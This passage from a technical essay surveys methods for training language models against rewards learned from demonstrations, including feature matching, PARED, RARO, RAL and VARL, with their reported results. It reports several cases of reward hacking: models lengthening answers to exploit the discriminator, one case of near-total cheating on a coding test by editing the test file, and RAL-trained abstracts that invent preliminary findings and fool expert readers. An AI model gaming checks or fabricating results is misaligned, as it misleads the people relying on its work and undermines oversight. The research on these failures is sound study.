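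*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it would. The study compares the embeddings of responses with the average embedding of safe ones. Much of the embeddings' apparent ability to predict safety across a full dataset comes from the prompts, since some questions get more unsafe answers than others. On one dataset, an embedding of the prompt alone scored 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. When the safe and unsafe responses had the same prompts, similarity to the average safe response scored 0.48. A method that compared each response with both the safe and unsafe averages scored 0.74.

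The embeddings therefore contain information about safety, but overall similarity hardly reflects it. Matching the average embedding exactly would still limit the share of unsafe answers somewhat, because safe and unsafe answers have different averages. But most of the distance between two answers comes from other properties, such as topic and wording. A model could remove most of its distance from the safe demonstrations by learning to sound like them, while remaining about as likely to give unsafe answers.

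## What happens when the features are a few named properties?

A developer who wants safe answers can measure safety directly instead of relying on a network's activations to reflect it. The list of features is then short, and most of them have names, such as length or harmlessness. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, matched features of this kind in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They chose the target averages themselves, whereas more recent work takes them from demonstrations.

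### Averages chosen by hand

Khalifa and colleagues started from a version of GPT-2 that wrote short, Wikipedia-style biographies. Only 7.4 percent of its biographies were about women, and they wanted 50 percent. This target applies to the whole collection, not to any single biography. A model could reach it in a useless way, by repeating one biography of a woman half the time and one of a man the other half.

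To rule this out, they looked for the distribution that has the required averages and the smallest KL divergence from the original model π₀. This is the maximum-entropy problem with a reference model, so the solution has the familiar form

p(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(w·φ(x))

With a single feature, equal to 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, we can work out w by hand. The odds of a woman's biography have to rise from 0.074/0.926 to 1, a factor of 12.5, so w is log 12.5, or about 2.5. The relative probabilities within each group don't change, so the biographies in each group stay as varied as before.

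The method has four steps:

1. Choose the features and a target average for each.
2. Draw a large sample from the original model, weight each text by exp(w·φ(x)), and adjust w until the weighted averages are close to the targets.
3. Train a copy of the model to imitate p. Nobody can sample from p directly, so the copy trains on texts from another model q, initially the original, and each text counts in proportion to p(x)/q(x).
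4. Whenever the copy is closer to p than q is, use the copy as the new q.

The last step matters most for rare properties. If one text in 10,000 has the property, almost every sample from the original model is wasted.

After training, 36.7 percent of the biographies were about women. Another run had four targets at once, and it missed by more when the target required a larger change. The share of sports biographies was supposed to fall from 19.5 to 10 percent and fell to 11.9, while the share of science biographies was supposed to rise from 1.5 to 40 percent and rose only to 20.1.

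Part of the shortfall may have arisen before training. In step 2, Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting w once the squared error fell below 0.01. With one feature, this allows an error of up to 10 percentage points, so the distribution p may itself have had as few as 40 percent women.

The other part is the difficulty of imitating p. To study it, they sampled a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them with ordinary supervised training. When the loss on held-out texts was lowest, only 56 percent of the model's own texts contained the word. Further training raised that share, but by then the model was overfitting. A property that is easy to check can therefore be hard to produce every time without the model drifting from its original distribution.

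The choice of divergence also matters. Step 3 minimizes KL(p ‖ π), which is large when the model rarely writes texts that are common under p. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) tried three alternatives on a task where every biography should mention science and half should be about women. All three did better than KL(p ‖ π). KL(π ‖ p), which is large when the model writes texts that are rare under p, worked best, but the model trained with it seemed to produce less varied output.

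Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, found the same trade-off when they trained models to write proofs for the Lean proof checker. The only feature was whether a proof is correct, and its target was 100 percent. Models trained with divergences close to KL(π ‖ p) were most often correct on a single attempt, while those trained with divergences close to KL(p ‖ π) solved the most theorems in 256 attempts.

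### Can an ordinary reward do the same?

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that reward maximization can't express a target like 50 percent women, because it scores each text by itself. This is true of a reward chosen without looking at the model. But KL-penalized training with β = 1 and a reward of 2.5 for each biography of a woman has exactly Khalifa and colleagues' p as its solution. That reward produces 50 percent women only if the model starts at 7.4 percent. If the model started at 20 percent, the same reward would raise the share to about 76 percent.

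*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) turns this into a method that estimates w from samples of the original model, then runs ordinary KL-penalized training with the reward w·φ(x). In simulations, this usually failed with more than 30 features, because no reweighting of the samples matched the target averages. A second version doesn't need w because it minimizes the squared distance between the model's averages and the targets, plus a KL penalty. It removed most of the error with up to 1,000 features.

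Smith and colleagues tested both versions on children's stories by Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. In the original model's stories about a lawyer, the lawyer was female only 18 percent of the time. Smith and colleagues required an even gender balance for each profession separately, which is per-prompt matching on a short list of prompts. The second version left less than a third as much imbalance as Khalifa and colleagues' method, but it moved the model further from the original. On six professions that were not in the training prompts, the balance improved for four and got worse for two, so matching on some prompts doesn't ensure a match on similar ones.

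### Averages taken from demonstrations

People can agree on a target for gender balance before training starts, but nobody knows in advance how long or how cautious an assistant's answers to children should be on average. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses demonstrations to determine these averages, with a method called PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations).

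Their assistant has to answer the same question differently for adults and for children. They took 2,000 prompts from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness and had GPT-5.1 answer each prompt once for each audience. They told it to help adults wherever it could do so safely, but with children to refuse when in doubt and suggest talking to a trusted adult. Despite the paper's title, no human wrote any of the 4,000 demonstrations. In a second experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the demonstrations, using prompts from a dataset called UltraFeedback.

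PARED describes each response by eight numbers:

- helpfulness and harmlessness, which Gemma 3 27B rates from 1 to 10 and PARED divides by 10
- the shares of the text that belong to each of five topics, which a statistical method derives from the words that tend to occur together
- length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

The topics come without names, so a developer can interpret only three of the eight features directly.

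The discriminator is a logistic regression, about the simplest classifier there is. It uses the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, which makes 44 quantities. If u is the list of these quantities for a response, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the expert wrote it is

D = σ(w·u + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The reward is log D. Each audience has its own discriminator, but a single policy serves both, and the prompt specifies the audience. The policy trains on its own responses with a KL penalty. Before computing each batch of rewards, PARED refits the discriminator, giving half the weight to the initial data and half to recent responses and the matching demonstrations.

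### When is the discriminator at chance?

To fit the discriminator, PARED maximizes

L(w, b) = E_E[log σ(w·u + b)] + E_π[log(1 − σ(w·u + b))]

If w and b are both zero, D is ½ for every response, and the discriminator is only guessing. Wiliński and colleagues prove that this is the best it can do exactly when all 44 averages match. At zero, the derivative of L with respect to b is ½ − ½ = 0, and the derivative with respect to w is

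½ · (E_E[u] − E_π[u])

If any average differs, this derivative isn't zero, and a small step in its direction gives a discriminator that does better than guessing. If all the averages match, both derivatives are zero, and because L is concave, this point is its maximum. The usual penalty on large weights doesn't change the result, since its derivative is also zero when the weights are zero.

PARED is therefore feature matching in Abbeel and Ng's sense, with 44 features instead of eight. The squares and products extend the guarantee to some non-linear rewards, such as a preference for answers of medium length, but not to rewards that depend on properties the eight original features don't measure.

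The match is also only an average over all the prompts for one audience, so it can hide differences between prompts. The helpfulness and harmlessness ratings would reveal some of these differences because they take the prompt into account, but length and topic shares would not.

A discriminator can also succeed by detecting differences other than the intended behaviour. When Wiliński and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's demonstrations with responses from GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, the discriminators ranked a random demonstration above a random response 87.5 percent of the time (a measure called AUC, for which chance is 50 percent). When the responses came from GPT-5.1 itself under neutral instructions, the AUC fell to 67.6 percent. Much of the original success therefore seems to come from differences between the two models, not from the behaviour the instructions asked for.

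This may help explain why the discriminators were only moderately good at choosing answers. GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring answer beat another picked at random in 58.2 percent of the comparisons that had a winner. Wiliński and colleagues suggest another reason, that the 16 answers were often too similar for the choice to matter.

### Matching the scores or maximizing them

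The main experiments trained Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's answers to 400 new prompts per audience with the same model's answers before training. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties.

The experiments included two alternatives to PARED. "Direct maximization" uses the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer each demonstration to a weaker response, without a separate reward. The table gives win rates without ties.

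| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Direct maximization | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| SFT, then direct maximization | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |

On Qwen, PARED improved on SFT for both audiences, from 71.9 to 80.1 percent for adults and from 85.8 to 91.5 percent for children. In one test conversation, a child asks how to use a pipe as a weapon. The original Qwen ends up listing ideas. The SFT model refuses and recommends talking to a trusted adult. The model with SFT and PARED also suggests what the child could do instead, such as physical activity to let off steam.

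The 95 percent intervals for SFT alone (75.7 to 81.9) and SFT with PARED (83.0 to 88.2) don't overlap, but the interval for SFT with DPO reaches 84.7, which overlaps with PARED's. The intervals account only for the limited number of test prompts, not for differences between training runs or bias in the judge, a single model. For children, the judge's instructions favour safer, more conservative answers, much like the instructions GPT-5.1 followed. This gives an advantage to a model that imitates the demonstrations, and people might judge differently.

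Direct maximization after SFT made Qwen worse than SFT alone, but the comparison with matching is not entirely fair. Both methods use the same ratings, but direct maximization uses the average of the two as its reward, which works poorly for dangerous requests. The helpfulness rater is told to give any refusal a 1 or 2, however harmful the request. So a refusal may get a 2 for helpfulness and a 9 for harmlessness, while dangerous instructions get a 9 and a 2, and both average 5.5. The reward is also the same for adults and children, whereas PARED can learn from the demonstrations that a refusal is the right answer for a child. PARED also uses the topic shares and length. A fairer baseline would maximize a reward with separate weights for each audience.

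On Gemma the order was reversed, with direct maximization reaching 75.9 percent and PARED after SFT reaching 61.8 percent. Almost all of PARED's gain over SFT came from the child audience. SFT alone left Gemma level with its original version, so perhaps Gemma's answers were already about as good as the demonstrations by the judge's scoring. In that case matching has little to offer, since it aims only for the expert's level, while maximization can go beyond it. However, PARED training from the original Gemma reduced the distance to the demonstrations' features by only 10 percent, so the weak result may instead mean that PARED barely matched them.

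PARED did relatively well when SFT was weak. With only 500 demonstrations, SFT brought Qwen to 57.9 percent, PARED alone to 64.6 percent and both together to 65.5 percent. With the DeepSeek demonstrations, SFT reached 56.1 percent and PARED alone 71.7 percent. Adding SFT before PARED lowered this to 66.6 percent, so starting with SFT is not always better.

### The length shortcut

Refitting the discriminator takes little compute because only a logistic regression changes. Wiliński and colleagues tested whether refitting was necessary by also training the Qwen SFT model against a discriminator fitted once and then frozen.

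The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminator's AUC fell to 0.076, which means it scored a demonstration as more expert-like than one of the model's responses in fewer than 8 percent of pairs.

The weights show how this happened. For adults, the discriminator had a weight of 2.57 on length and 2.75 on squared length. Ignoring the terms that multiply length by other features, lengthening a response from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the discriminator's odds that it came from the expert by about 11. The formula had been fitted to responses of ordinary length, and nothing in it limited the reward for longer ones. This is reward over-optimization, but a developer can find the cause by reading a short list of weights.

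With refitting, the average length rose only to 648 tokens and the AUC stayed near 0.54. Once responses become too long, their length becomes evidence that the expert didn't write them, and the reward for length falls. The win rate was 85.8 percent with refitting and 58.1 percent without. Damani and colleagues found a similar length shortcut in VARL, which combines a discriminator with verifiable rewards.

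A simpler remedy worked about as well. Without length among the features, the frozen discriminator gave a win rate of 83.7 percent after SFT, and the refitted one gave 84.6 percent. When training started from the original Qwen, leaving out length helped far more than refitting did:

| Qwen2.5-3B, 4,000 demonstrations | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| From the original model, with length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
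| From the original model, without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| From the SFT model, with length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| From the SFT model, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The judge evaluated the runs with and without the length feature in separate batches, so small differences mean little, but 12 points is a large gap. In theory an extra feature strengthens the guarantee, but here it also added an easy way to raise the score during training.

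### Better answers, worse match

If PARED works by matching features, the distance between the model's features and those of the demonstrations should fall during training. Wiliński and colleagues measured this distance with the squared maximum mean discrepancy over the eight features. Each run has its own topics, so only changes within a run are meaningful.

| Model and demonstrations | From the original model | From the SFT model |
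|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GPT-5.1 | 0.0650 → 0.0199 | 0.0075 → 0.0236 |
| Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0280 → 0.0062 | 0.0073 → 0.0112 |
| Gemma, GPT-5.1 | 0.1543 → 0.1384 | 0.0047 → 0.0079 |

The distance fell in all three runs that started from the original models and rose in all three that started from the SFT models, but PARED still raised the win rate of every SFT model. For Qwen with the GPT-5.1 demonstrations, the distance tripled while the win rate rose from 79.0 to 85.8 percent. The difference in length distributions alone grew from about 31 to 154 tokens. A closer overall match therefore can't explain why the SFT models' answers improved, although some of the 44 averages may still have moved closer, since the distance compares whole distributions.

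Training on the model's own responses could have helped under almost any reward. EBFT's experiments did not rule out this explanation, but the comparison with direct maximization here is evidence against it. Direct maximization used the same number of training steps and the same KL penalty, yet it lowered Qwen's win rate.

Another possible explanation is how PARED refits the discriminator. Half of the weight stays on the initial data, so the discriminator compares the demonstrations with a blend of old and new responses. Suppose the SFT model averages 0.80 on harmlessness and the demonstrations average 0.85. When the policy reaches 0.85, the blend averages only 0.825, so the discriminator still rewards more harmlessness. The blend would average 0.85, leaving the discriminator no better than chance, only when the policy reached 0.90. PARED may therefore move a model from the SFT model toward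 the expert and then past it. If the judge gives higher scores to responses further in that direction, the scores rise while the match gets worse. Comparing the demonstrations only with recent responses would test this explanation.

In the runs without length, a frozen discriminator did almost as well as a refitted one. A frozen discriminator is a fixed reward, and training against it doesn't stop when the averages match, although a reward with squared terms can peak at a moderate value. These runs therefore suggest that matching mattered less than the weights. The demonstrations may have been useful mainly because they showed how to weight the ratings and topics for each audience. If so, PARED works by finding a reward worth maximizing, which Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't cover.

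## Can a trained discriminator find the features that matter?

PARED's discriminator could use only the eight measurements its developers chose. A developer can instead train a language model as the discriminator and give it the text of each answer, so nobody has to list the features. But the discriminator may then rely on whatever difference is easiest to detect, such as length.

### Why adversarial text generation lost at first

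In an image GAN, the discriminator's gradient passes through every pixel to the generator. A text generator picks discrete tokens, and no gradient passes through that choice. SeqGAN, which Lantao Yu and colleagues published in 2017, instead trains the generator with policy gradients, using the discriminator's score as a reward.

Many text GANs followed, and some wrote better sentences than models trained to maximize likelihood, as in SFT. But a model can improve its average sentence by giving up variety. Lowering any language model's sampling temperature has this effect because it favours likely words. If a model gives two words probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, halving the temperature changes them to 69 and 31 percent. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia and colleagues (2018) varied the temperature to compare models on quality and diversity together. Likelihood training gave a better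 trade-off than GANs on every metric they studied. A later GAN, described in *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), greatly narrowed the gap. It did slightly better than likelihood training on one metric, but another comparison suggested that likelihood training still gave more diverse text.

Since then, pretrained language models have made much better discriminators possible, because they can already do some arithmetic and follow an argument. TextGAIL (2021) used pretrained models for adversarial imitation, but its evaluation covered the quality and diversity of text, not whether a discriminator could train a model to answer correctly. Sun and van der Schaar's *Inverse-RLignment* showed that a classifier learned from demonstrations can pick the best of several answers. It did not train the classifier and the policy against each other.

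Likelihood training has also become harder to apply. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but most recorded demonstrations contain only the answer, which leaves SFT no reasoning to train on.

### Likelihood with the reasoning missing

Suppose a model answers a question q by writing some reasoning z and then an answer a. The probability of the answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it:

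π(a | q) = Σ π(z, a | q), summed over z

Maximizing the likelihood of the expert's answers would require this sum, which covers far too many texts to compute. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid it by learning a reward r(a, q) for answers. KL-penalized training with that reward has the usual solution, proportional to π₀(a | q)·exp(r(a, q)/β). The gradient of the expert answers' log-likelihood with respect to the reward's parameters is then

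(1/β) · (E_E[∇r] − E_π[∇r])

Following this gradient raises the reward for the expert's answers and lowers it for the policy's. If r is a weighted sum w·φ, then ∇r is φ, and the gradient is the expert's feature expectations minus the policy's, as in Ziebart and colleagues' method. Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, replaces the weighted sum with a language model, so training can choose the features.

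The reward in RARO is the probability that the discriminator labels an answer as the expert's. With this reward, the gradient becomes an ordinary policy-gradient update in which the discriminator receives 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy receives 1 when the discriminator labels its answer as the expert's. Because the reward lies between 0 and 1, an unlimited discriminator would measure total variation, up to a constant factor.

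The derivation assumes that the policy is optimal for the current reward before each reward update, whereas RARO updates both together. RARO also departs from the derivation by giving the discriminator two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the policy, and letting it choose one or declare a tie. It does this because, as the policy approaches the expert, a discriminator that judges one answer at a time can only guess, which makes the policy's reward very noisy.

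For maths, when the discriminator declares a tie, it receives a reward of 0.55 and the policy receives 0.6. If the two answers are equally good, guessing gives the discriminator 0.5 on average, so it should declare a tie. More generally, it should declare a tie whenever its chance of picking the expert's answer is below 55 percent. Once the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, they all receive 0.6, so the policy can't learn anything more from the reward.

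Half of the discriminator's training comparisons come from a replay buffer of the policy's earlier answers. Without the buffer, the policy could return to tricks that the discriminator no longer detected. In one run without it, the discriminator's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the discriminator eventually scored every comparison as a tie. Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm has a similar safeguard, because each new reward must separate the expert from all the policies collected so far.

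### What RARO learned

Cai and colleagues first tested RARO on a version of Countdown in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The expert solutions came from GPT-5. RARO raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 2.0 to 54.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for SFT and 57.7 percent for RLVR. Allowing the RARO model twice as much reasoning as in training raised its accuracy to 61.3 percent.

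The next tests used DeepMath (a set of about 103,000 maths problems) and poems from the Poetry Foundation. For poetry, GPT-5 compared each model's poem with the human original. The table also includes a method that rewards reasoning for making the model more likely to produce the expert's answer.

| Test and method | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath accuracy: SFT | 35.7% | 39.0% | 42.3% |
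| DeepMath accuracy: model's own probabilities | 37.7% | 43.1% | 49.3% |
| DeepMath accuracy: RARO | 41.3% | 49.1% | 57.5% |
| DeepMath accuracy: RLVR | 50.9% | 55.8% | 66.2% |
| Poetry win rate: SFT | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.9% |
| Poetry win rate: RARO | 7.8% | 17.2% | 25.0% |

RARO beat the methods that use only demonstrations but scored 7 to 10 points below RLVR on DeepMath. Removing the replay buffer lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy from 41.3 to 35.4 percent, about the same as SFT. Judging answers one at a time lowered it to 36.9 percent. Removing the tie option lowered it to 38.6 percent, but this drop is less certain because each figure has a standard error of about 2 points.

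A discriminator could produce the DeepMath result without understanding maths. The expert's answer is usually short, so the discriminator can check whether the two answers match. Suppose it declares a tie when they match and guesses otherwise. An answer that matches the expert's then gets a reward of 0.6, and any other answer gets 0.5 on average. The comparison therefore works as a weak verifier that favours correct answers.

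There is some evidence that RARO's discriminator learned more than this. Cai and colleagues had the 7B model write 16 answers to each problem, then used the discriminator to pick one through a knockout tournament, without showing it the expert's answer. Accuracy rose from 57.8 to 68.4 percent, so the discriminator must have been able, to some extent, to tell which answers were right. On poetry, the same method left the 7B model's win rate at 25.0 percent, though it helped the 3B model.

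### Judging one answer at a time

Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL) is a harder test of whether a discriminator can recognize correct answers. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) train a separate discriminator that receives the task and a single answer, with no reference answer for comparison. It doesn't receive the policy's reasoning or write any of its own. It outputs one token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one, and its probability for A is the policy's reward. Training skips most of the discriminator's updates while it is too accurate, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the policy.

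A separate discriminator can be larger than the policy. Bou and colleagues tested this on three tasks where they could check the answers but did not use the checks as RAL's reward:

| Task (size of policy) | SFT | RLVR | RAL, discriminator of the policy's size or similar | RAL, largest discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication (0.6B) | 0.005 | 0.938 | 0.861 (0.6B) | 0.949 (4B) |
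| Countdown-Code (1.7B) | 0.449 | 0.858 | 0.718 (1.7B) | 0.878 (32B) |
| SMILES-to-formula (8B) | 0.945 | 0.679 | 0.773 (8B) | 0.816 (32B) |

In Countdown-Code, the policy must write an arithmetic expression inside a small Python program, and a readable program that fails scores 0.2. On this task, the smaller discriminators stopped helping or made the policy worse as training went on. With the 14B discriminator, RAL came close to RLVR, and with the 32B one it had passed RLVR by step 4,000. These results show that RAL can match a verifier on multiplication and Countdown-Code, but they don't show that it is better, because the 95 percent intervals for RAL and RLVR overlap on both tasks and RAL trained for longer.

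A discriminator can teach multiplication without working out the product, because it can learn partial checks. For 4,321 × 8,765, the last digit must be 5 and the product must be near 38 million, so an answer that ends in 3 or is near 50 million must be wrong. The right answer passes every check. Consistent with this explanation, the discriminator tended to give lower scores to answers further from the true product, and this relationship was stronger for larger discriminators.

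SFT's accuracy of 0.005 is weak evidence about how imitation compares with adversarial training, because the SFT model had to state the product immediately, while the RAL model could work it out first. A 0.6B model that answers immediately probably can't represent the expert's policy. In SMILES-to-formula, the model reads a molecule written as a line of text, such as "CCO" for ethanol, and counts its atoms to get the formula, C2H6O. An 8B model can apparently learn to do this without writing any reasoning, and SFT beat RAL by 13 points on this task.

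RLVR did worst on this task, perhaps because the verifier gives every wrong answer the same score. The policy therefore learns nothing from a problem when all eight of its attempts fail. A discriminator can still score a nearly correct answer higher than a random guess.

Bou and colleagues also gave their discriminators information about which features matter. For Countdown-Code, they included in the prompt the rules for a valid solution and whether the policy had changed the file that tests its answer. They also used a program to remove incorrect solutions from the references. For multiplication, they described the reference answers in the prompt as exact products. The discriminators still had to learn to recognize a correct answer, but they didn't have to discover that correctness was what distinguished the references from the policy's answers.

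### Correctness or style

When answers are longer and more varied, a discriminator can often tell demonstrations from the model's answers without judging correctness. Damani and colleagues trained a 7B model to fix bugs in Python programs, using a discriminator of the same size and 22,000 human fixes. When the discriminator's score was the only reward, the model learned to make small edits as people do, but its accuracy did not improve. They infer that correctness is harder to learn from demonstrations than edit size. A program contains many signs of who wrote it, unlike the answer to a multiplication problem, which contains only digits. A larger discriminator or longer training might have helped, as in the RAL experiments.

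Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the same problem when the expert's reasoning is available. They label the expert's reasoning as good, along with any of the policy's reasoning that reaches the expert's final answer. The bad examples are reasoning that reaches a different answer and expert reasoning with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a reversed sign. Labelling all of the policy's reasoning as bad would teach the discriminator to recognize the expert's style.

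Using the final answers in this way raised a 3B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 31 to 56 percent. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and adding the deliberate errors raised it to 0.54. So most of the improvement came from checking whether final answers agree, which for short answers is close to having a verifier.

Fanconi and colleagues tested three models on three datasets. With the best of three ways of spacing rewards along the reasoning, their method did better than SFT in seven of the nine combinations but worse than RLVR in all nine. More frequent rewards often made training worse. On GSM8K, a 7B model reached 85.8 percent accuracy with one score at the end of its reasoning but only 38.4 percent with a score for every token. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not. The discriminators were more reliable for choosing among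 finished answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers was better than picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings.

### Adding a verifier

If a verifier can check correctness, the discriminator can concentrate on everything else. Damani and colleagues' method, VARL, multiplies the two rewards:

reward = V × D

The reward is V × D, where V is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. A wrong answer therefore gets no reward, even if it looks human. The discriminator trains only on answers that pass, so it can't identify the policy's answers by spotting wrong ones. On any prompt, the policy's average reward is the share of its answers that pass multiplied by the average D of those answers.

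In the bug-fixing experiment, VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent and made edits about as small as the human ones. RLVR was about as accurate but tended to rewrite the whole program, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. In a story-writing experiment, a language model replaced the verifier and compared each story with a human one. VARL raised the win rate from 2 to 22 percent. RLVR's win rate was slightly higher, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10 percent of the human stories.

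VARL also reduced cheating on a version of Countdown-Code in which the model could pass by changing the test. About 10 percent of the demonstrations contained this kind of cheating. With RLVR, the model cheated in more than 96 percent of its answers, even when a KL penalty held it near the SFT model. With VARL, it cheated in about 1 percent, and its true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent.

For example, suppose the policy cheats in 90 percent of its passing answers and the expert cheats in 10 percent. The best discriminator gives a cheating answer a D of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.1, and an honest one a D of 0.9. An honest correct answer then receives nine times the reward, so cheating should decline. Damani and colleagues observed that cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell.

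But the final cheating rate of 1 percent is better than exact matching would produce, which is 10 percent, the rate in the demonstrations. Once the policy cheats less often than the expert, the best discriminator would reward cheating more than honest work. That reward may not have brought cheating back because the policy produced so few cheating answers to reinforce.

Developers using VARL still choose what the discriminator receives. For bug fixes, it receives the program but not the reasoning, and for stories, it receives another model's short descriptions of plot, style and tone. It can find differences that nobody named, but only within this material.

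### The oyster problem

In open-ended writing, a policy can also earn a high score by repeating one successful theme. Bou and colleagues trained an 8B model to write research abstracts from a single prompt that did not specify a field. The references were all medical or biomedical, and RAL's discriminator had to learn this from them and pass it to the policy through the reward. The share of biomedical abstracts rose to nearly 100 percent. Their variety fell at first, then returned to about its original level.

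For comparison, Bou and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a frozen discriminator. They gave it a real abstract alongside each generated one and told it in the prompt that the real ones were medical or biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its final 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. These abstracts varied in wording, but their topic was not biomedical by the researchers' definition.

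A discriminator that keeps training would quickly learn to detect such a theme. Suppose one real abstract in a thousand is about oysters and microplastics, but 98 percent of the policy's abstracts are. The best discriminator then gives that theme a D of about 0.001. A frozen discriminator's score for an oyster abstract stays the same no matter how many the policy has already written.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, however. The frozen discriminator was a different model that had never trained on the references. It compared pairs of abstracts and gave a reward of 0 or 1, whereas RAL's discriminator gave a probability for a single abstract. A cleaner test would compare RAL's discriminator with a frozen copy of it, as Wiliński and colleagues did with PARED's.

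The identical prompts also matter because they let a discriminator that reads one abstract at a time detect a lack of variety, which is harder when every prompt is different.

### Convincing abstracts with invented findings

The largest RAL experiment used about 20,000 research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The policy wrote each grant's abstract from its title. It had 32 billion parameters, and the discriminator had 235 billion. For the final test, Bou and colleagues showed readers a title with one real and one generated abstract and asked which was generated. The readers were five language models and a group of people who had or were studying for a PhD in a biomedical field. The table shows how often they chose wrongly. Random guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time.

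| Source of the abstract | Human readers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| The same model before RAL | 44% | at most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

RAL clearly made the abstracts harder for language models to detect. The improvement with human readers is less certain, because the policy was already close to chance before training and the margin of error for RAL's 55 percent is 9 points. The other models had no training on NIH abstracts, so their lower rates may mostly reflect an unfamiliar style.

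As training continued, the abstracts increasingly described preliminary findings and hypotheses based on them. One abstract, about treating acute kidney injury, reports that the team's nanomedicine worked better in mice than the most advanced drug candidate. The policy was given only the title and had no information about any such experiment. This abstract deceived all five language models and most of the human readers.

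The task required some invention, since the prompt called for a plausible abstract and included no results, but the example still shows a limit of this kind of discriminator. Real abstracts often mention preliminary findings, so the policy learns to mention them too. In Abbeel and Ng's terms, truth is a missing feature, because even a perfect discriminator that reads only the title and abstract can't detect whether the findings exist.

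The reward can even discourage honesty. An abstract that admits the team has no preliminary results would look less like the references, so the discriminator would tend to score it lower. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the policy and the discriminator. The discriminator could then check each claim against the evidence, although it would still have to learn to do so.

### What the theory still promises

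Let z be the part of an answer that the discriminator receives. If p_E and p_π are the expert's and the policy's probabilities for z, the best discriminator is D = p_E(z)/(p_E(z) + p_π(z)), as in GAIL but with the labels reversed. Damani and colleagues show that, ignoring the verifier, the policy's average reward is then

½ − ¼ Σ (p_E(z) − p_π(z))² / (p_E(z) + p_π(z))

The sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. It is zero only when the two distributions of z are equal, so the average reward is highest when they match. An exact match guarantees the expert's average value for any true reward that depends only on the prompt and z. This guarantee does not extend to rewards that also depend on reasoning the discriminator never receives or on facts outside the text.

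With a verifier, even the best discriminator doesn't guarantee that the policy will match the demonstrations. Suppose one policy always passes the check and has an average D of 0.3, while another passes half the time and has an average D of 0.5. VARL gives the first a higher reward (0.3 versus 0.25), although only the second policy's passing answers match the demonstrations. This is sensible if correctness matters more than matching.

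Near-chance discriminator accuracy is also weaker evidence that a policy matches the expert than it may seem. On multiplication, RAL's discriminator approached 50 percent accuracy as the policy approached 95 percent. The policy's only detectable fault by then was the roughly 5 percent of its answers that were wrong. A perfect discriminator would catch all of these and still be only about 52.5 percent accurate on an equal mix of real and generated answers. If 1 percent of an assistant's answers were dangerous and the rest matched the expert's, a perfect discriminator would be 50.5 percent accurate.

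This theory doesn't guarantee that training reaches a match. Suppose the assistant's answers are g hundred words too long, and the discriminator penalizes length with weight w. At each step, the discriminator adds 0.1g to w, and the assistant shortens its answers by 0.1w hundred words. When the answers reach the right length, w is still positive, so the assistant keeps shortening them and overshoots. The two then circle the solution, moving slightly further away at each step. After 100 steps, they are 64 percent further from it than at the start.

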